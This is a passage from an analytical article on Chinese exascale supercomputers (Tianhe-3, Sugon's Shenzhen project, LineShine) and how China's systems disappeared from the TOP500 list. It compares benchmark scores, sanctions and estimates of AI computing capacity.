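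The evidence for Tianjin is older and more direct. TOP500's *Prototypes of China’s Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*, from 2018, places a Tianhe-3 prototype at the Tianjin centre and expects the full machine in 2020. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, which summarises reporting on Kahaner's talk, also places the finished machine in Tianjin. In 2023 a Chinese buyer sought 360,000 node-hours on MT-3000 processors and justified buying them from Tianjin without a tender by saying that no other centre could supply them. The Next Platform itself quotes this notice. A 1,024-node prototype could provide those node-hours in about two weeks, so the notice places the processors in Tianjin but doesn't establish how many there were.

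The dates also suggest that Tianhe-3 and Xingyi are separate machines, since Kahaner described a completed Tianhe-3 two years before Guangzhou presented Xingyi as new. DatacenterDynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* treats them as separate and takes Xingyi to be about twice as fast as Tianhe-2, which would mean a peak of roughly 200 petaflop/s. That estimate is unreliable because the Chinese reports compare only the two machines' general-purpose CPU power, and Tianhe-2 gets most of its speed from accelerators. The Next Platform thought a 200-petaflop/s machine was too small to attract so much attention and suspected a mistranslation.

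Most likely, Tianhe-3 is in Tianjin and Xingyi is a different machine in Guangzhou whose speed is unknown. The rumoured 2.05 exaflop/s would still refer to Tianhe-3. The Next Platform first used that figure in November 2023, before the Guangzhou launch, when it still placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin.

### Sugon's machine for Shenzhen

OceanLight and Tianhe-3 grew out of two of the three exascale prototypes that China had built by 2018. Sugon built the third. Its full-size version was planned for the national centre in Shenzhen in 2022 and was meant to reach two exaflop/s, according to DatacenterDynamics, which does not specify whether this was peak or sustained speed.

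Sugon's design depended on American technology much more than the other two did. Its processors came from its affiliate Hygon, which licensed AMD's x86 technology through a joint venture. The Next Platform wrote that the processors looked "an awful lot like" AMD's Zen design. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* warned in 2018 that Washington might cut off such licences, which would "effectively scuttle" China's plans for domestic x86 supercomputers. In June 2019, the Commerce Department put Sugon and Hygon (spelled "Higon" in its notice) on the Entity List.

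Sugon continued with the project at first. Early in 2021 Depei Qian of Beihang University, who had presented the three prototypes in 2018, said the company would use a new version of the Hygon processor with Hygon's own accelerator, the DCU. In his talk that November, Kahaner doubted that Sugon could make the change soon, and DatacenterDynamics expected the machine to miss its 2022 date.

The same DatacenterDynamics article cites a claim by the trade publication HPCwire that operators provisionally entered two other systems, of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, for the TOP500 in 2019 and withdrew them before publication. Either would have taken first place from Summit, which scored 148.6 petaflop/s. If the claim is right, operators were already withholding some Chinese results two years before the exascale machines were left off the list. The article does not identify the two systems, and nothing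 connects them to Sugon's Shenzhen project.

Hygon's chips did go into one large supercomputer, ORISE, which produced the 80-petaflop/s result in the reactor-steel study. It has 7,086 nodes, each with one Hygon processor and four DCUs. Han and colleagues put its peak at 200 petaflop/s, a tenth of the speed planned for the Shenzhen machine, and compare the DCU to AMD's MI60 accelerator.

A newer machine looks more like the one Qian described. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports runs on an exascale system called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. Each of its 5,632 nodes has two processors and eight accelerators, and the system's software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's platform for programming accelerators. This would be consistent with Hygon hardware, but the description doesn't include the manufacturer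 or site. To reach a peak of one exaflop/s in FP64, each accelerator would need to supply about 22 teraflop/s, three times as much as a DCU in ORISE.

Sugon has meanwhile returned to building very large systems, this time for AI. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) reports that a cluster in Zhengzhou now has 60,000 of the company's accelerators, twice as many as in February.

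Shenzhen eventually got its exascale machine, LineShine, but with a different design. LineShine uses Arm-based processors with no separate accelerators, whereas Sugon had planned x86 chips. Dongarra writes that hardware development began in 2023. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, had presented Tianhe Xingyi that year and directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026). Dongarra's report mentions unnamed partners but not Sugon's project, so it is unclear whether LineShine replaced that machine or began as a separate plan.

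## What did the list stop showing, and what did LineShine's entry in 2026 restore?

In November 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems on the list, and they supplied 31.9 percent of the list's combined HPL performance, according to TOP500. By November 2026 China had 18 systems and ranked seventh by number of systems, Xinhua reported.

The counts for June 2023 and the edition before it come from TOP500's June 2023 release. The June 2025 counts come from the Wikipedia article *TOP500*, and the June 2026 counts from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

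| Edition | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 175 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Operators had submitted all the Chinese machines that later disappeared from the list. Machines drop off because the list has a fixed length, so newcomers push out the slowest entries, and because operators retire old machines. The unsubmitted machines explain why nothing replaced the Chinese systems that left. TechSpot counts only one new Chinese system for 2023, so 29 older ones must have left between November 2022 and June 2023. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) puts China at 40 systems in November 2025. The fastest was still TaihuLight, which was nine years old and ranked 24th.

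The list can't show how many replacements are missing. The Next Platform wrote in November 2025 that the Chinese national labs and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois were boycotting the list, even if they ran HPL while testing new machines. Scores may therefore exist for some of the absent systems.

China's own Top 100 list fills only part of the gap. The 2023 edition shows that Chinese centres and companies kept building: 21 of its 50 fastest machines dated from 2021 to 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. But the exascale machines were still missing from the edition that insideHPC described in 2025. The compilers also withhold vendor names, which makes entries hard to match with systems known from research papers.

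### How much performance is missing

OceanLight has a leaked HPL score of 1.05 exaflop/s and Tianhe-3 would score somewhere between 0.95 and 1.57, so together they would add 2.0 to 2.6 exaflop/s to the list.

The 500 systems on the November 2026 list sustained a combined 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). With the two unlisted Chinese machines, the total would be 21.6 to 22.2 exaflop/s, so the published figure is 9 to 12 percent too low. A year earlier, the published total was 14.99 exaflop/s and the shortfall was larger, at 12 to 15 percent.

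The effect on China's share is larger. LineShine supplies 11 percent of the November 2026 total. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were added, the three machines would supply about a fifth of the corrected total. That is below China's share in 2019, but it excludes the other 17 listed Chinese systems and every smaller machine that nobody submitted.

### LineShine before the list

LineShine's processor appeared in a research paper almost a year before the machine entered the TOP500. In August 2025 Guo and colleagues, whose rocket-flame program ran on OceanLight, reported that they had also tested it on an "LS pilot system" with 256 nodes, each containing two LX2 processors. They did not identify the site or the chip's maker, and said only that each node had "over 256" cores, whereas each node in the finished machine has 608.

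The pilot had as many nodes as one cabinet of LineShine. If its chips ran at the same speed as LineShine's, its peak was about 31 petaflop/s, and at LineShine's efficiency it would have sustained about 25, enough for a place in the top 100 in June 2026.

The full machine dates from 2025, according to its TOP500 entry (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). The Shenzhen centre unveiled it in May 2026, a month before it took first place (Harold, *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*).

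### The design

LineShine is the only one of the five listed exascale machines without graphics processors (GPUs). Three of the others get most of their speed from GPUs that work alongside general-purpose processors, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses chips that combine the two. Each of LineShine's LX2 processors has 304 general-purpose Arm cores, and each core has its own unit for multiplying matrices. Lu Yutong, the chief designer, calls this "a new online-acceleration supercomputing architecture" in a statement that Dongarra quotes.

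The listed peak speed can be calculated from the matrix unit in each core. In one clock cycle, the unit can multiply each of eight FP64 numbers from one matrix by each of eight from another and add the 64 products to running totals, for a total of 128 operations. At 1.55 gigahertz, each processor's 304 cores perform 60.3 trillion operations a second, and the 45,360 processors together reach the listed 2.736 exaflop/s. A program that can't express its work as matrix multiplication has a much lower peak speed.

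Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside the package. Programmers or their software must keep the most heavily used data in the fast memory.

### What the scores show

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and the accompanying list show LineShine ahead of El Capitan, the previous leader, on two of three benchmarks.

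| | LineShine | El Capitan | LineShine's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, FP64 (exaflop/s) | 2.736 | 2.821 | |
| HPL (exaflop/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 | 1 |
| HPCG (petaflop/s) | 22.00 | 17.41 | 1 |
| HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 4 |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 | |

El Capitan has the higher peak, but LineShine leads on HPL because it sustains 80 percent of its peak, against 64 percent for El Capitan. LineShine is less energy-efficient, performing 52 billion operations a second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan.

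LineShine also took first place from El Capitan on HPCG, the memory-bound test. Its HPCG score is 3.7 times OceanLight's, while its HPL score is only about twice OceanLight's leaked score, so LineShine's designers have improved the balance between memory and arithmetic. But its HPCG score is still only 1 percent of its HPL score. That ratio is about the same as El Capitan's and lower than the 3.6 percent of Japan's six-year-old Fugaku.

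LineShine does worst on HPL-MxP, the test closest to AI work. Its chips are only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, which limits how much a program can gain from lower precision. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score, while El Capitan's is 9.2 times its own. Germany's JUPITER Booster has less than half LineShine's HPL score but almost exactly the same HPL-MxP score.

Scientists have also run research applications on most of the machine. According to People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), 22 applications have each run on more than 10 million cores. Of the entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards, Dongarra counted 14 that used LineShine. Three of the 14 became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize.

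*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the large runs, a brain simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 nodes. Such simulations are poorly suited to supercomputers because neurons fire rarely and send signals to scattered destinations. The nodes therefore exchange huge numbers of messages averaging 357 bytes, but the network needs several thousand bytes at a time to run efficiently. The program bundles messages going the same way and uses the delay before a signal reaches the next neuron to send some of them early. To save memory, it regenerates connections when it needs them instead of storing them all.

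The simulation sustained 24.4 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of the peak performance of the nodes it used. That is close to the HPCG score and is a better guide than HPL to LineShine's performance on problems limited by memory and communication.

### What LineShine's builders still withhold

The entry makes LineShine much easier to check than OceanLight or Tianhe-3, two other Chinese exascale machines, but the LX2's designer, factory and manufacturing process are all secret.

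The published details only hint at who designed the LX2 and how it was made. Lockwood found that the machine's software includes a mathematics library and a communication library from Huawei. Both could be useful on an Arm machine with another company's processor, so they don't establish that Huawei designed the LX2. The chip draws 690 watts at its peak of 60.3 teraflop/s, or about 87 billion operations a second per watt, nearly twice the figure for Tianhe-3's MT-3000. A newer manufacturing process could explain some of the gain, but matrix units also save energy.

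The machine's full size is slightly uncertain. The HPL run used 22,680 nodes, which Feng and colleagues give as the total, but Lockwood infers 23,552 from a diagram Lu presented.

### Why submit this one?

Tom's Hardware suggests that LineShine's designers had little to fear from sanctions because the machine contains no Western parts that Washington could cut off. People's Daily describes its processors, memory, network and software as Chinese. But OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also have Chinese processors, and their operators still kept them off the list.

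LineShine's designers say they built it without government funding, but this is difficult to assess because nobody has named an investor. Lu directs the national centre that houses the machine and is also a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, a public university that takes credit for the project in *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The designers' claim can therefore be true of the construction money, but hardly of the whole effort.

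Addison Snell, chief executive of the supercomputing analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters it was surprising that the Chinese had submitted the machine and wanted recognition, but not that it was so fast. That motive fits Lu's own article, which, as summarised by People's Daily, presents LineShine as the result of rebuilding Chinese supercomputing on an independent and controllable basis.

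Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that China was "hoping to convince the world export controls are useless" and counting on people to ignore the details. The HPL-MxP result supports part of this criticism, because LineShine is much less impressive in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. But the controls were also meant to hold back supercomputers for science and weapons research, and LineShine's FP64 speed is directly relevant to that work.

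A wish for recognition explains why engineers would want to submit the machine, but the engineers behind the 2021 machines had wanted recognition too, so it does not explain why officials allowed this submission.

### The November 2026 list

China's other flagship systems stayed off the list after LineShine's entry. TOP500 (2026) noted in November, "No other big system from China was reported." The list as a whole changed little, with 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June.

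One smaller Chinese newcomer was CTyun HPC, a cloud system from the state-owned operator China Telecom. ServerNews reports that it combines Hygon processors with accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese chip designer, and that Hygon's chips had last entered the TOP500 in 2018. Hygon has been on the Entity List since 2019, so the new entry suggests that at least one Chinese company now sees little danger in showing a sanctioned supplier's products. China's total still fell from 30 to 18, so with at least one Chinese arrival, at least 13 of the 27 systems that left must have been Chinese.

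### AI computing is mostly off the list

Cloud companies rarely submit their AI systems to the TOP500, which leaves a larger gap in the list than the missing Chinese flagships do. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

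Goodrich told Reuters that if such companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, allows a rough check. The list counts a GPU's internal processing blocks as cores, and Eagle's 2,073,600 cores correspond to 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips. These sustained 39 teraflop/s each on HPL, so about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine if they worked together as efficiently as Eagle's. Several companies have bought more than that, but for Goodrich's claim to hold, five of them would each have to run HPL efficiently on a single machine of that size. Newer AI chips also give up FP64 speed for faster low-precision arithmetic, which makes them less suited to HPL.

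LineShine compares much less favourably for AI work. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under one petaflop/s in FP16, so LineShine's FP16 peak of 11 exaflop/s equals that of about 11,000 H100s, which is fewer than Eagle has.

Outsiders have only rough estimates of China's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, attributes about 75 percent of the performance recorded in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Reuters cites the paper's finding that Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. But the dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and China's actual share could easily be larger because its operators publish little.

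Epoch AI's 71 percent figure also puts China's share below 29 percent, because the remainder includes Europe, the rest of Asia and every other American company. This limit holds only if Epoch AI has counted Chinese-made chips reasonably well. It also applies only to hardware ownership and leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad.
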